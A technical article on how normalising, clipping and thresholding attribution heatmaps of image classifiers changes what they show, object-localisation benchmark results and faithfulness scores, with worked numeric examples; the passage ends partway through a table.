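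*Feature Accentuation* (2024), which introduces a way to exaggerate whatever a network responds to in a picture, gives an example of how scaling each map separately can mislead. Bananas that fill a picture can look less important than they are, while in a picture with no bananas, any faint trace of them in the map is amplified. The two maps can end up looking similar.

Maps for different classes in the same picture raise the same problem. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used guided backpropagation on photographs containing several kinds of object. After the maps were reduced to two levels, those for different classes agreed on nearly every pixel, so any difference between the classes had to be in the size of the scores, which normalisation hides.

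### One scale for a set of maps

To make maps comparable, *Feature Accentuation* pools the scores of all the maps in a list $v$ and takes two percentiles of that list, $P(v, p_1)$ and $P(v, p_2)$. A score $u$ from any of the maps then becomes

$$d(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \le P(v, p_1) \\[4pt] \dfrac{u - P(v, p_1)}{P(v, p_2) - P(v, p_1)} & \text{if } P(v, p_1) < u < P(v, p_2) \\[8pt] 1 & \text{if } u \ge P(v, p_2) \end{cases}$$

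The results control how much of the exaggerated feature is visible at each point, so a feature can appear across a whole picture or not at all.

For the two 100-pixel maps, the pooled 99th percentile is 4. The scale in the table starts at zero so that scores below the cut-off stay in proportion. The table lists background, object and outlier in that order.

| Top of the scale | Strong map | Weak map |
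|---|---|---|
| Each map's own maximum | 0.01, 0.04, 1 | 0.01, 0.04, 1 |
| Pooled maximum, 100 | 0.01, 0.04, 1 | 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.01 |
| Pooled 99th percentile, 4 | 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.0025, 0.01, 0.25 |

If every map is divided by the largest score in the whole set, one extreme score can darken them all. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) therefore chose the 99th percentile of the whole set in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. They trained networks to detect damaged barley grains and drew one attribution map four ways, dividing by the maximum or the 99th percentile of either that map or the whole set.

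On the pooled percentile scale, the weak map's object is at level 3 of 255, which looks black. This correctly shows that the map is weak, but a reader who wants to see where its strongest evidence lies needs a separately scaled copy.

A pooled percentile can also saturate a whole map. In a set of 100 maps of equal size, each map holds 1% of the scores, so clipping at the pooled 99th percentile could clip every score in the strongest map and none in the others. Pooling helps with coarse Grad-CAM maps if only a few have outliers. But if every 7 by 7 map has one, outliers make up about 2% of the pool, and the 99th percentile falls among them.

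The scale also depends on which maps are in the set, so adding a few strong maps can darken all the others even though their scores have not changed. *A Data Aggregation Visualization System supported by Processing-in-Memory* (2025) makes this objection to scaling any data by its maximum and warns that percentiles can also cause problems. Most of its diagrams instead compare each cell with its expected value. For attribution maps, a developer can calculate the cut-off once from a reference set and keep it for later maps. Users of Zennit, for example, can fix both ends of the scale.

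In video, the frames of a clip can share one scale. *Expresso-AI* does this for all 16 frames of a clip, so a frame with little attribution looks faint next to a frame with a lot. If each frame had its own scale, the colours could flicker whenever the strongest pixel changed. The paper's maps were much smoother than the usual pixelated maps of single images. But each clip still has its own scale, so the colours can't show whether one patient's clip has stronger attributions than another's.

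Two other approaches make weak maps fainter without pooling. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found Grad-CAM maps with scores close to zero and added a small constant to the normalising divisor. With a constant of 1, max normalisation gives the strong 100-pixel map a peak of 0.99 and the weak one a peak of 0.5. The constant has the same units as the scores, so each attribution method needs its own. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) compares two pictures that activate the same neuron and limits the total intensity of their maps by how similar the pictures are with respect to that neuron, so dissimilar pictures get faint maps.

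Tětková and colleagues argue that the scores of one attribution method should be comparable across images. This is doubtful for plain gradients, which can be tiny when the model is most confident, as in the fireboat example. On a shared scale, such a map would look almost black, even though the picture may have had a large influence on the output. A shared scale is easier to justify when the size of the scores has a fixed meaning.

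### Shares of the total and units of the output

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores turns it into a share of the total:

$$d_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

In the 100-pixel map, the sum is 226, so each background pixel gets 0.004, each object pixel 0.018 and the outlier 0.44. These shares show whether an object received a larger part of the attribution in one map than in another, but not which map is stronger, because the weak map has the same shares. The formula also fails when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Scores of +5 and −4 add up to 1, so they would become 500% and −400%.

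In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) avoided this by setting negative attribution scores to zero before dividing by the sum. The raw scores add up to a CLIP model's rating of how well a picture matches a text. The researchers used CLIP models to predict where people look while they listen to a sentence. People who hear "the boy will eat" tend to look at a cake before anyone mentions it, and the researchers tested whether a verb like "eat" shifted attribution towards the cake more than "move" did.

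The effect was statistically significant in all four models when Shankar and colleagues removed negative scores, in three when they shifted the scores so that the lowest became zero, in two when they used softmax, and in none when they used the raw scores. They concluded that negative scores were unreliable or at least uninformative for this task. They had only 18 pictures and preferred the normalisation that worked best on them, so the result may not carry over to other data.

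Integrated gradients offer a more meaningful unit because the scores add up to the change in the output. If a class probability rises by 0.90 from the baseline to the picture, and the scores have the same pattern as in the 100-pixel map, the outlier accounts for 0.40 of the rise, the nine object pixels together for 0.14 and the background for 0.36. In the weak map, the scores add up to only 0.009, so the picture barely changed the probability. This difference is visible if both maps use the same colours for the same amount of probability.

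Such a scale works only if all the maps explain the same kind of output. Many researchers explain the logit, the score that a classifier converts into a probability. A rise of 4.6 in the logit can take the probability from 0.50 to 0.99, or from 0.99 to 0.9999. Two maps with equal totals in logits can therefore represent very different changes in probability. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains a linear classifier and a small neural network, and compares only the rankings within each model on the grounds that their outputs are on different scales.

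The maps also need the same baseline and the same division of the input into parts. Doubling a picture's resolution in each direction splits one pixel's attribution among four, so each new pixel is about a quarter as bright on a fixed scale. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, warns that scores for pixels, patches and words are not directly comparable unless researchers state how they grouped the parts.

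Other methods also produce scores in units of the output. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records the class score each time. A pixel's score is roughly the average class score when that pixel is visible. This gives all RISE maps for a classifier a common range from 0 to 1, but zero no longer means "no influence". If the average class score over the covered pictures is 0.3, an irrelevant pixel also gets about 0.3.

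### Comparing different attribution methods

Maps from different methods often have no common unit. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) combines maps from three methods. RISE gives values between 0 and 1, PolyCAM multiplies activations and can give any positive value, and SmoothGrad gives gradients that are usually close to zero. If the raw maps were averaged, PolyCAM would dominate. A pooled percentile has the same flaw, because the method with the largest values would set the scale.

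*MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool for comparing explanations, scales each explanation by its largest absolute score, to a range from −5 to 5. Outliers can still distort the comparison, because if one method gives a single feature an extreme score, the other features look less important than they do under a method with more even scores.

Tětková and colleagues used ranks instead. They transformed each method's scores to the same bell-shaped distribution, keeping their order, and averaged the results pixel by pixel. On many of their tests, the average map did better than a randomly chosen method. The transformation stops any one method from dominating the average, but it gives a method whose scores barely differ between pixels as much weight as one whose scores differ greatly. Changing the distribution can also affect test results. Until September 2014, a benchmark for predicting where people look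 adjusted all the maps to one distribution. Bylinskii and colleagues report that this step was dropped after it was found to raise some models' scores and lower others'.

Two methods that share a unit need not give a pixel the same score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that methods that collect gradients along different paths between the same baseline and input divide the same total differently. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* presents Reveal-IG, whose scores have the same unit as those of integrated gradients but add up to the model's expected response over a range of altered inputs, rather than its response to a single input.

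### A display that keeps the original scores readable

A figure can show each map twice, once scaled separately to show where the evidence lies and once on a scale shared across maps to show how strong it is. Each copy needs a colour bar labelled in the original units. Hofmann's function can label its colour bar this way, but by default the bar runs from −1 to 1 for every map.

The labels also show how strongly a curved scale bends. If the largest score is 100, half brightness stands for 50 on a linear scale, 25 on a square-root scale and about 9 on a logarithmic scale with $c = 1$. Without the labels, a reader would probably take half brightness to mean half the score.

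The colour bar should mark the cut-off. For a set of maps, the number of clipped pixels should be given for each map, because a total can hide one saturated map. On the shared scale that ends at 4, the strong 100-pixel map has one clipped pixel, which holds 44% of the map's attribution, and the weak map has no clipped pixels.

*Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026), a study of how recolouring biomedical images changes the answers of AI models, reports that clipping affected 197 of 200 images in one dataset. The median image had 24% of its pixels at the top value, and the worst had 45%. These were microscope images rather than attribution maps, but reporting the same figures for a heatmap would show how much of it is saturated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a checklist for researchers to report whether they normalised, clipped, smoothed or recoloured their scores, and whether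 they kept the signs.

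## How does normalisation change object localisation results?

Researchers often test attribution maps by checking whether they can locate an object. In this test, called weakly supervised object localisation, they take a classifier trained only on class labels, automatically convert its class activation map (CAM) into a box, and compare that box with one drawn by a person.

Bae and colleagues describe the usual steps. The program enlarges the map to the size of the picture and sets a threshold at a fixed fraction of the map's largest score. It keeps the pixels above the threshold and draws a box around the largest connected region. In many tests, the box counts as correct if the area it shares with the box a person drew is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

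A single outlier can make this procedure miss most of the object. In the 100-pixel map with 90 background pixels at 1, nine object pixels at 4 and an outlier of 100, a threshold at 20% of the maximum is 20, so only the outlier passes. Keeping the object and dropping the background would require a threshold between 1% and 4% of the maximum. If the outlier scored 4 like the rest of the object, the threshold would have to be between 25% and 100% of the maximum, so no single percentage works for both maps.

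Thresholds relative to the maximum are still common. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) sets its threshold at 35% of the maximum and describes this as common practice. *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 45% to locate ships and aircraft in radar images. At 30%, the box took in too much background, and at higher thresholds it covered only part of the target. The best of three thresholds varied considerably between images, so the paper suggests adapting the threshold to each image.

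The choice of threshold can also change which method looks best. Cai and Abhayaratne compared LayerCAM, which combines maps from several layers, with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. In the published results, the object was both named and located correctly in 47.2% of pictures with LayerCAM, against 45.4% with Grad-CAM++. Averaged over all thresholds from zero to the maximum, LayerCAM scored lower, at 27.3% against 28.9%. In a related test on outlining objects, Cai and Abhayaratne explain that LayerCAM gives high values to a few points and low values to most of the others. As the threshold rises, most of the object falls below it.

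### Replacing the maximum with a percentile

In 2020, Bae and colleagues proposed a threshold based on the 90th percentile of the map, $P_{90}$, instead of its maximum:

$$\tau = 0.35 \times P_{90}$$

They used the same two numbers for every network and dataset. The two maps compared earlier show the effect. One peaks at 0.239, while the other has its strong values spread out and a maximum of 0.032.

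| Map | Threshold from the maximum | Pixels kept | Threshold from the percentile | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High peak | 0.048 | 23% | 0.028 | about 35% |
| Spread out | 0.006 | 40% | 0.008 | about 35% |

The thresholds based on the maximum are about 20% of each map's maximum. The percentile rule lowers the first map's threshold to about 0.028 and raises the second's. Using 12% of the maximum would also give about 0.028 for the first map, but it would lower the second map's threshold to 0.004, half of what the percentile rule gives.

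Bae and colleagues tested the rule on photographs of 200 bird species and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes for VGG16, an older image classifier, when the program is given the right class. It also includes a second change, which sets negative weights in the CAM to zero.

| Change | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
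| None | 53.68 | 59.65 |
| 90th percentile instead of maximum | 65.90 | 62.08 |
| Negative weights set to zero | 64.30 | 60.44 |
| Both | 76.42 | 62.77 |

Neither change affects the network's predictions. VGG16's classification accuracy on the bird pictures was 69.95% with or without them, so the 12-point gain came entirely from drawing the box differently. Bae and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger for birds because most birds share feathers and wings, so a classifier has to tell species apart by small details, which makes the peaks in its maps narrower.

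Clipping at a percentile helps only if the percentile falls among the values of the object pixels. Suppose the nine object pixels and the outlier of 100 form a two-by-five rectangle, and the true box surrounds all ten pixels.

| Reference value | Threshold at 35% | Pixels kept | Overlap with true box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, 100 | 35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 95th percentile, 4 | 1.4 | 10 | 1 |
| 90th percentile, 1.3 | 0.46 | 100 | 0.1 |

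The 90th percentile is too low here because the object covers only a tenth of the map. The whole background passes the threshold, and the box is as wrong as the one from the maximum. Bae and colleagues searched only between the 80th and 100th percentiles because even the 80th can be close to zero when the object is small.

Their experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the percentile itself. They compared it with only one fixed share of the maximum, and a better share might have reduced the difference. On OpenImages, a third dataset, they did use a score that covers all thresholds, and VGG16 improved from 58.1 to 59.6. But that test also included two other changes, one of which altered the training.

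### Giving every normalisation its best threshold

A year later, Kim and colleagues compared four normalisations and chose the best threshold for each. In the formulas, $m$ is the smallest score in a map, $M$ the largest, and $P_q$ a low percentile.

| Normalisation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Min-max | $(s_i - m)/(M - m)$ |
| Max | $s_i/M$ |
| Upper percentile | $(s_i - m)/(P_{90} - m)$ |
| Lower percentile | $(s_i - P_q)/(M - P_q)$ |

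The upper-percentile formula is their version of the rule from Bae and colleagues. It in effect clips the top of the map by giving every score above the 90th percentile a value above 1, so those scores pass any threshold between 0 and 1. The lower-percentile formula is their own proposal, called inferior value removal. It in effect clips the bottom of the map by making every score below $P_q$ negative, so those scores never pass a positive threshold.

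For birds and ImageNet, Kim and colleagues measured accuracy at required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, picked the best threshold for each level and averaged the three results. In one of their most accurate set-ups for birds, the share of correct boxes fell from 98.7% at 0.3 to 89.3% at 0.5 and 49.6% at 0.7. For OpenImages, where people had marked the objects' exact outlines, they measured how precisely the map picked out object pixels across all thresholds. The table gives the average results for plain CAM on three networks.

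| Normalisation | Birds | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 61.13 | 62.36 | 60.01 |
| Max | 62.37 | 63.50 | 61.37 |
| Upper percentile | 60.23 | 63.57 | 57.21 |
| Lower percentile | 64.29 | 64.18 | 60.62 |

Compared with min-max normalisation, using the upper percentile improved localisation on ImageNet and worsened it on birds and OpenImages. Kim and colleagues found this pattern for plain CAM and all five other training methods they tested. The lower percentile was best on birds and ImageNet, while max normalisation was best on OpenImages for every method but one.

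The choice of normalisation sometimes mattered more than the choice of training method. The Hide-and-Seek method hides random patches of the training images so that the network learns to use more of the object. On birds, it scored 60.58 with min-max normalisation, slightly below plain CAM, and 67.85 with the lower percentile, more than three points above plain CAM. A researcher who used only min-max normalisation would have concluded that hiding patches didn't help.

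The paper's abstract reports significant gains over min-max normalisation in all evaluated cases. That holds for the averages over three networks, but not for every individual network. The results table has 54 combinations of training method, network and dataset, and the lower percentile scored below min-max in five of them, by only 0.10 to 0.34 points. Three of those five used the ACoL training method.

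### Why low outliers are harder to fix with a threshold

Choosing the best threshold doesn't cancel the effect of normalisation, because all the pictures in a dataset share that threshold. A threshold $t$ on a min-max-normalised map corresponds to this cut-off in the original scores:

$$\tau = m + t(M - m)$$

If researchers chose $t$ separately for each picture, min-max and max normalisation could produce the same boxes, because either could place the cut-off anywhere between zero and the maximum. When all pictures share one $t$, the cut-off depends on each map's smallest and largest scores.

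For example, two maps might both have a background of 1 and an object whose pixels score between 2 and 4. The lowest score is 0 in the first map and −100 in the second. With min-max normalisation and $t = 0.4$, the cut-off in the first map is 1.6, which separates the object from the background. In the second map, the cut-off is −58.4, and every pixel except the outlier is above it. Raising $t$ to 0.977 moves the second cut-off to 1.6 but the first to 3.9, which leaves only the strongest parts of the object. Max normalisation with $t = 0.4$ gives a cut-off of 1.6 in both maps.

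Max normalisation has the same problem when only some of the maps have a high outlier. The next table shows the results of all four formulas on the 100-pixel map, first with an outlier of 100 and then with one of −100. Each cell gives the background value and then the object value, with values above 1 shown as 1. The lower percentile is the 5th.

| Normalisation | Outlier of 100 | Outlier of −100 |
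|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0, 0.03 | 0.97, 1 |
| Max | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.25, 1 |
| Upper percentile | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Lower percentile | 0, 0.03 | 0, 1 |

The upper percentile separates object and background best when the outlier is high and worst when it is low. With a low outlier of −100, subtracting the minimum raises the background to 101 and the object to 104. The 90th percentile of the shifted values is 101, so background and object both reach the top of the scale and no threshold up to 1 can separate them. If the object covered 20 pixels instead of nine, the percentile would be 104 and the background would be 0.97, the same as with min-max normalisation.

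Kim and colleagues found evidence of such failures in real maps. With min-max normalisation and Hide-and-Seek, the program failed to locate the bird in almost every picture whose CAM had a minimum below −0.07. For VGG16, the standard deviation of the maxima was about 11 times that of the minima on birds, 12 times on ImageNet and 18 times on OpenImages. Kim and colleagues recommend max normalisation when this ratio is high, as on OpenImages.

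The smaller variation did more harm, likely because a map with a higher maximum often has higher scores over the whole object, and dividing by the maximum corrects for that. A very low score in one corner of the picture is unrelated to the object's scores, and subtracting it raises the scores of the entire background.

However, outliers explain only part of the gain from the lower percentile. Kim and colleagues chose the percentile for each network using separate images with bounding boxes. For birds, the best choices were the 45th percentile for one network and the 60th for the other two. A cut-off at the 60th percentile removes more than half the map, including many positive scores, so it also filters out background. Max normalisation, which does not use the minimum, achieved 1.24 of the 3.16 points gained on birds. The lower percentile also had an advantage in the comparison because it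 was tuned, whereas max normalisation and the fixed 90th percentile needed no tuning.

### Why the two papers disagree about high outliers

Bae and colleagues found that using the upper percentile raised accuracy on birds by 12 points, while Kim and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by about one point. The experiments differ most in how they set the threshold. If high peaks make the usual threshold too strict for most pictures, lowering it for all pictures fixes much of the problem without a percentile. Bae and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed, so the gain they measured for the percentile includes this correction. Kim and colleagues used the best threshold for each normalisation, so only the effect of differences between pictures remained.

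The two teams also tested different formulas. In their paper, Bae and colleagues define the threshold as a share of the percentile, without using the minimum. Kim and colleagues followed the published code, which they say subtracts the minimum first. Subtracting the minimum makes the threshold sensitive to low outliers again. In a map with 79 background pixels at 1, 20 object pixels at 4 and an outlier of −100, a 35% threshold is 1.4 under the printed formula, and only the object pixels exceed it. With the minimum subtracted, the 35% threshold corresponds to an original score of −63.6, and the background pixels exceed it too.

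The upper percentile has another drawback when thresholds can vary. It maps the top tenth of pixels to 1 or above, so the program always keeps at least a tenth of the picture, which can be too much for a small object. It also removes the differences among the strongest pixels, which probably explains the large loss on OpenImages, where the score is higher for maps that rank object pixels above all others.

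The papers also measured localisation differently. Bae and colleagues required an overlap of 0.5, while Kim and colleagues averaged over three overlap levels. Even at 0.5, plain CAM with the upper percentile scored 71.61 on birds in the later paper and 65.90 in the earlier one. Kim and colleagues attributed the difference to better training settings.

They also tried clipping at both ends, which worked much better than using the upper percentile alone but slightly worse than using the lower percentile alone. Capping the high scores therefore brought no further benefit once they had dealt with the low ones and tuned the threshold. On ImageNet, though, the upper percentile beats the method it replaces in both papers, by 2.4 points in one and 1.2 in the other, so high outliers do harm results there, even with the best shared threshold.

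### What happens without negative weights

Feature maps are never negative, so a CAM can contain negative scores only because some feature maps have negative weights. Setting those weights to zero, as Bae and colleagues proposed, therefore prevents low outliers. In *Supplementary material for Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues repeated the comparison with this change. The table again shows averages for plain CAM.

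| Normalisation | Birds | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 66.85 | 63.17 | 61.31 |
| Max | 66.54 | 62.83 | 61.17 |
| Upper percentile | 65.68 | 64.68 | 57.02 |
| Lower percentile | 67.45 | 63.94 | 61.04 |

Max normalisation no longer beats min-max, as expected now that the smallest score is not far below zero. On ImageNet, the upper percentile is now best for all six training methods in the table, although the accompanying text names only four. The lower percentile is still best for every method on birds, and min-max is best on OpenImages.

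The ranking of the normalisations therefore depends on how the CAM was made. With negative weights, low outliers dominate, and a lower cut-off helps most on ImageNet. Without negative weights, high outliers are the main remaining problem on ImageNet, and an upper cut-off helps most.

On bird images, removing negative weights improved localisation more than any normalisation did. It raised the score with min-max normalisation from 61.13 to 66.85, while the best normalisation of the original map reached 64.29. But the new map leaves out evidence against the class, and its cells no longer add up to the class score. Bae and colleagues also warn that removing negative weights works less well in pictures with several objects, where those weights can belong to feature maps that respond to an object of another class.

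### Box size and the rule for drawing the box

These choices still matter in recent work. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared maps with 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease on chest X-rays. Qiu kept the pixels above 50% of each map's range, which is the same as min-max normalisation with a threshold of 0.5. The resulting CAM boxes were typically almost six times as large as the radiologists' boxes, and Qiu then raised the threshold.

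| Threshold | CAM box area, compared with true box | Correct at overlap of 0.1 | Correct at overlap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.92 times | 52.7% | 14.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.09 times | 58.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.75 | 1.45 times | 58.6% | 5.9% |

Raising the threshold improved the results under the lenient overlap standard but halved them under the strict one. The best threshold depends on how much overlap is required, so Kim and colleagues chose one for each overlap level.

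The threshold also affected how CAM compared with PACE, a new method Qiu designed. PACE multiplies a normalised CAM by a second normalised map showing how unusual each part of the X-ray is compared with 1,000 others. At the lenient standard, PACE was 10.8 percentage points better than CAM when both used a threshold of 0.5. When Qiu adjusted CAM's threshold so that both methods drew boxes of about the same size, the lead fell to 5.0 points, so about half of the apparent advantage came from CAM's oversized boxes.

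Qiu also tried drawing the box around the region containing the map's highest score instead of the largest connected region. CAM's accuracy barely changed, from 52.7% to 52.2%, but PACE's fell from 63.6% to 42.0%. Evidently, the highest score in a PACE map was often outside the diseased region.

Kim and colleagues used maps with smoother peaks, and their results may not carry over to maps that break into separate regions. Across 13 kinds of map, Qiu found that the more fragmented a map was after thresholding, the more its accuracy depended on the rule for drawing the box. Most of these maps came from the same two networks, so the 13 results are not independent.

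### Clipping layers instead of pixels

Clipping can also happen before the final map is computed. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a Grad-CAM map for every convolutional layer of a network, not just the last one. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes. Each layer's importance score is the average of its Grad-CAM weights, or zero if that average is negative. The method clips these scores at a percentile $p$, rescales the positive ones to between 0.1 and 1, and uses the results as weights in a sum of the layers' maps.

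In a hypothetical network whose four layers have importance scores of 1, 2, 3 and 21, the layers' weights would be 0.1, 0.145, 0.19 and 1 without clipping. Clipping at 3 lowers the last layer's weight to 0.19, the same as the third layer's, so no single layer dominates the map. But the method doesn't clip the scores of individual pixels, so an outlier inside a layer's map can remain.

The researchers tested six networks on photographs that each contained one kind of object. They measured overlap with the object's exact outline rather than with a box around it. In the version of the paper that a journal accepted in 2026, the best results came from DenseNet121 on pictures it classified correctly.

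| Map | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer only | 0.390 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.428 |
| Winsor-CAM, best single percentile | 0.445 |
| Winsor-CAM, best percentile for each picture | 0.468 |

The last row is the paper's main result, but nobody could achieve it in normal use because it requires the object's true outline. For each picture, Wall and colleagues tried 11 percentiles and reported the one whose map overlapped most with that outline. They describe this as simulating an expert who adjusts the percentile by hand, although an expert would not have the true outline.

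Winsor-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM falls from 0.078 to 0.055 when it uses one percentile for all pictures instead of the best one for each. More than two thirds of the remaining lead comes from using all the layers, since a plain average of them scores 0.428. Clipping and weighting together add the other 0.017. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 0.398 against 0.391, even though Winsor-CAM used the best percentile for each picture.

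Wall and colleagues separated object from background with Otsu's method rather than a share of the maximum. Otsu's method picks a threshold for each map by splitting its scores into the two groups whose averages differ most, taking the groups' sizes into account. Shifting or stretching all the scores moves the threshold along with them, so the choice between max and min-max normalisation makes no difference apart from rounding. Outliers still affect the result. In the 100-pixel map with an outlier of 100, Otsu's method puts the outlier in one group and the remaining 99 pixels in the other, so the object disappears again.

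### Why a good box does not prove a faithful explanation

The four normalisations that Kim and colleagues compared all start from the same CAM of the same network. Switching from the upper percentile to the lower one raises the score for Hide-and-Seek on birds from 58.09 to 67.85, but does not change the network's reasoning or the attribution scores. The switch improves the boxes drawn from the map without making the map a better explanation of the prediction.

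A faithful map can also score badly. Wall and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises wolves by the forest behind them. An accurate map would highlight the trees, and a box drawn around the highlighted area would miss the wolf. A method that moved the highlight to the animal would score higher while hiding the flaw. Cai and Abhayaratne similarly say that maps designed to explain predictions may highlight background or other objects. They designed Region-CAM to cover whole objects so that its maps could be used to train other networks.

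Overlap can be high for reasons unrelated to how the network reached its decision. On pictures that DenseNet121 classified wrongly, Winsor-CAM had an average overlap of 0.316, compared with 0.232 for Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues think this is probably because they chose the best percentile for each picture.

Objects also tend to appear in predictable places. Qiu moved each CAM box, without resizing it, to the centre of the X-ray or to another position that did not depend on the map. CAM was reliably better than the strongest of these controls for only two of seven signs of disease. The position of an eighth sign, an enlarged heart, was so predictable that a control box was correct every time by one lenient measure. A normalisation that produces large boxes near the centre could therefore score well with very little information from the map.

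Qiu also measured faithfulness directly by masking one small square of the X-ray at a time, recording how much the class score changed, and comparing the resulting ranking of the squares with their ranking in the map. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. On DenseNet-121, the correlation was 0.223 for CAM, 0.205 for Grad-CAM and 0.154 for PACE. PACE was therefore the least faithful of the three, although it was the best at locating disease by the lenient standard. It was also the least faithful on two other networks and on a second set of X-rays. This is unsurprising, because half of its information comes from a network that had no part in the prediction. Qiu recommends CAM for understanding why the classifier predicted a disease, and PACE for finding the affected region.

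## Which evaluation scores depend on how the map was scaled?

Qiu's faithfulness test compared two rankings, so rescaling the maps could not have changed its result. Other tests use the scaled values themselves. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as a weakness of class activation maps (CAMs) that the network computes its class score from the raw map while people look at a normalised one.

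The table sorts common scores by what they use. It assumes that the largest score in the map is positive.

| Evaluation score | What it uses | Max | Min-max | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion, pointing game, rank correlation | Order | No effect | No effect | Creates ties |
| Pearson correlation | Distance from the mean | No effect | No effect | Changes it |
| Share of attribution in a region | Ratios | No effect | Changes it | Changes it |
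| Average drop | Scaled values | Changes it | Changes it | Changes it |
| Squared error, structural similarity | Scaled values | Changes it | Changes it | Changes it |

### Scores that use only the order of the pixels

*Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) describes the steps of the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion blackens a fixed number of pixels at a time, starting with the strongest, and records the class probability after each step. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under its probability curve. The pointing game checks whether the strongest pixel lies on the object, and rank correlation compares the order of the pixels in two maps.

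Max and min-max normalisation both turn a score $s_i$ into $d_i = a s_i + b$ with $a > 0$. Then $d_i - d_j = a(s_i - s_j)$ has the same sign as $s_i - s_j$, so the order of the scores and all four results stay the same.

Clipping never reverses the order of two pixels, but it can give them the same score. In a 224 by 224 pixel map, clipping at the 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the same top score. A deletion test that removes 1,000 pixels per step removes all of these in the first step, so its curve doesn't change. A test that removes one pixel at a time has to order the 500 by some other rule, such as their position in the image, so its curve can change.

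Ties can also inflate pointing game scores. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) introduced Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless map that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top left corner. In Torres Figueroa's results for a vision transformer, Fake-CAM scored a hit in 99.8% of pictures, compared with 66.1% for the best real methods. The program probably counted a hit if any of the tied pixels lay on the object. Under that rule, clipping can turn a miss into a hit. If the outlier in the 100-pixel map lies outside the object, the raw map misses, but after clipping at 4 the outlier ties with the nine object pixels and the map scores a hit.

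Some programs accidentally make an order-based score depend on scale. Bylinskii and colleagues describe two programs for calculating AUC, the probability that a pixel people looked at scores higher than one they did not. The first uses every score in the map as a threshold, and the second uses only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Suppose people looked at the nine object pixels in the 100-pixel map. The first program gives an AUC of 0.99. After min-max normalisation, the object is at 0.03 and the background at 0, so none of the second program's thresholds separates them, and it gives an AUC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. Clipping the map at 4 before normalising raises the second program's AUC to 0.99.

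### Correlations

Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two maps by the product of their standard deviations. Adding a constant to one map changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations. Multiplying one map by $a > 0$ multiplies both the covariance and that map's standard deviation by $a$, so $a$ cancels and the correlation stays the same.

The correlation is still sensitive to outliers in the raw scores. The table compares the 100-pixel map with two variants, one with the same outlier but a different set of nine object pixels, and one with the same object pixels but the outlier elsewhere in the background.

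| Second map | Pearson | Pearson, both clipped at 4 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outlier, different object | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Same object, different outlier | −0.01 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

One pixel almost entirely determines the unclipped Pearson correlation. Clipping the maps first or using ranks is a better way to check whether they highlight the same object. But if the outlier is the reason for the output, the unclipped correlation is more informative.

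*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports rank and Pearson correlations between maps made before and after randomising parts of a network. When the final classification layer was randomised, rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson correlation. A few strong pixels that stayed in place could cause this gap, but the two curves alone cannot establish that they did.

Normalised scanpath saliency, an eye-tracking score, subtracts the map's mean, divides by the standard deviation and averages the results at the pixels where people looked. Shifting or stretching the map doesn't change the score, but Bylinskii and colleagues, who analysed it, warn that an outlier at one of those pixels makes it very high. They estimated that a perfect prediction would average 3.29 on their 300 pictures. In the 100-pixel map, the outlier has a normalised value of 9.9 and an object pixel 0.18. Clipping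 the map at 4 gives the outlier and the object pixels a value of 3.0 each.

### Shares of the attribution

The energy-based pointing game measures how much of a map's attribution lies on the object. Let $A$ be the attribution in a region of $n$ pixels, and $T$ the total over all $N$ pixels. Max normalisation divides $A$ and $T$ by the same number, so the share $A/T$ stays the same. Min-max normalisation first subtracts the smallest score $m$ from every pixel, and the share becomes

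$$\frac{A - nm}{T - Nm}$$

This equals $A/T$ only if $m$ is zero or the region's share of the attribution equals its share of the picture. If $m$ is positive, subtracting it increases the share of a region whose average attribution is higher than that of the whole picture.

The next table gives the nine object pixels' share of the total score in the 100-pixel map, and the Gini index, a common measure of how concentrated a map is. The index is 0 if all pixels score the same and close to 1 if a single pixel has the entire total.

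| Processing | Share in the object | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| None, or max | 16% | 0.54 |
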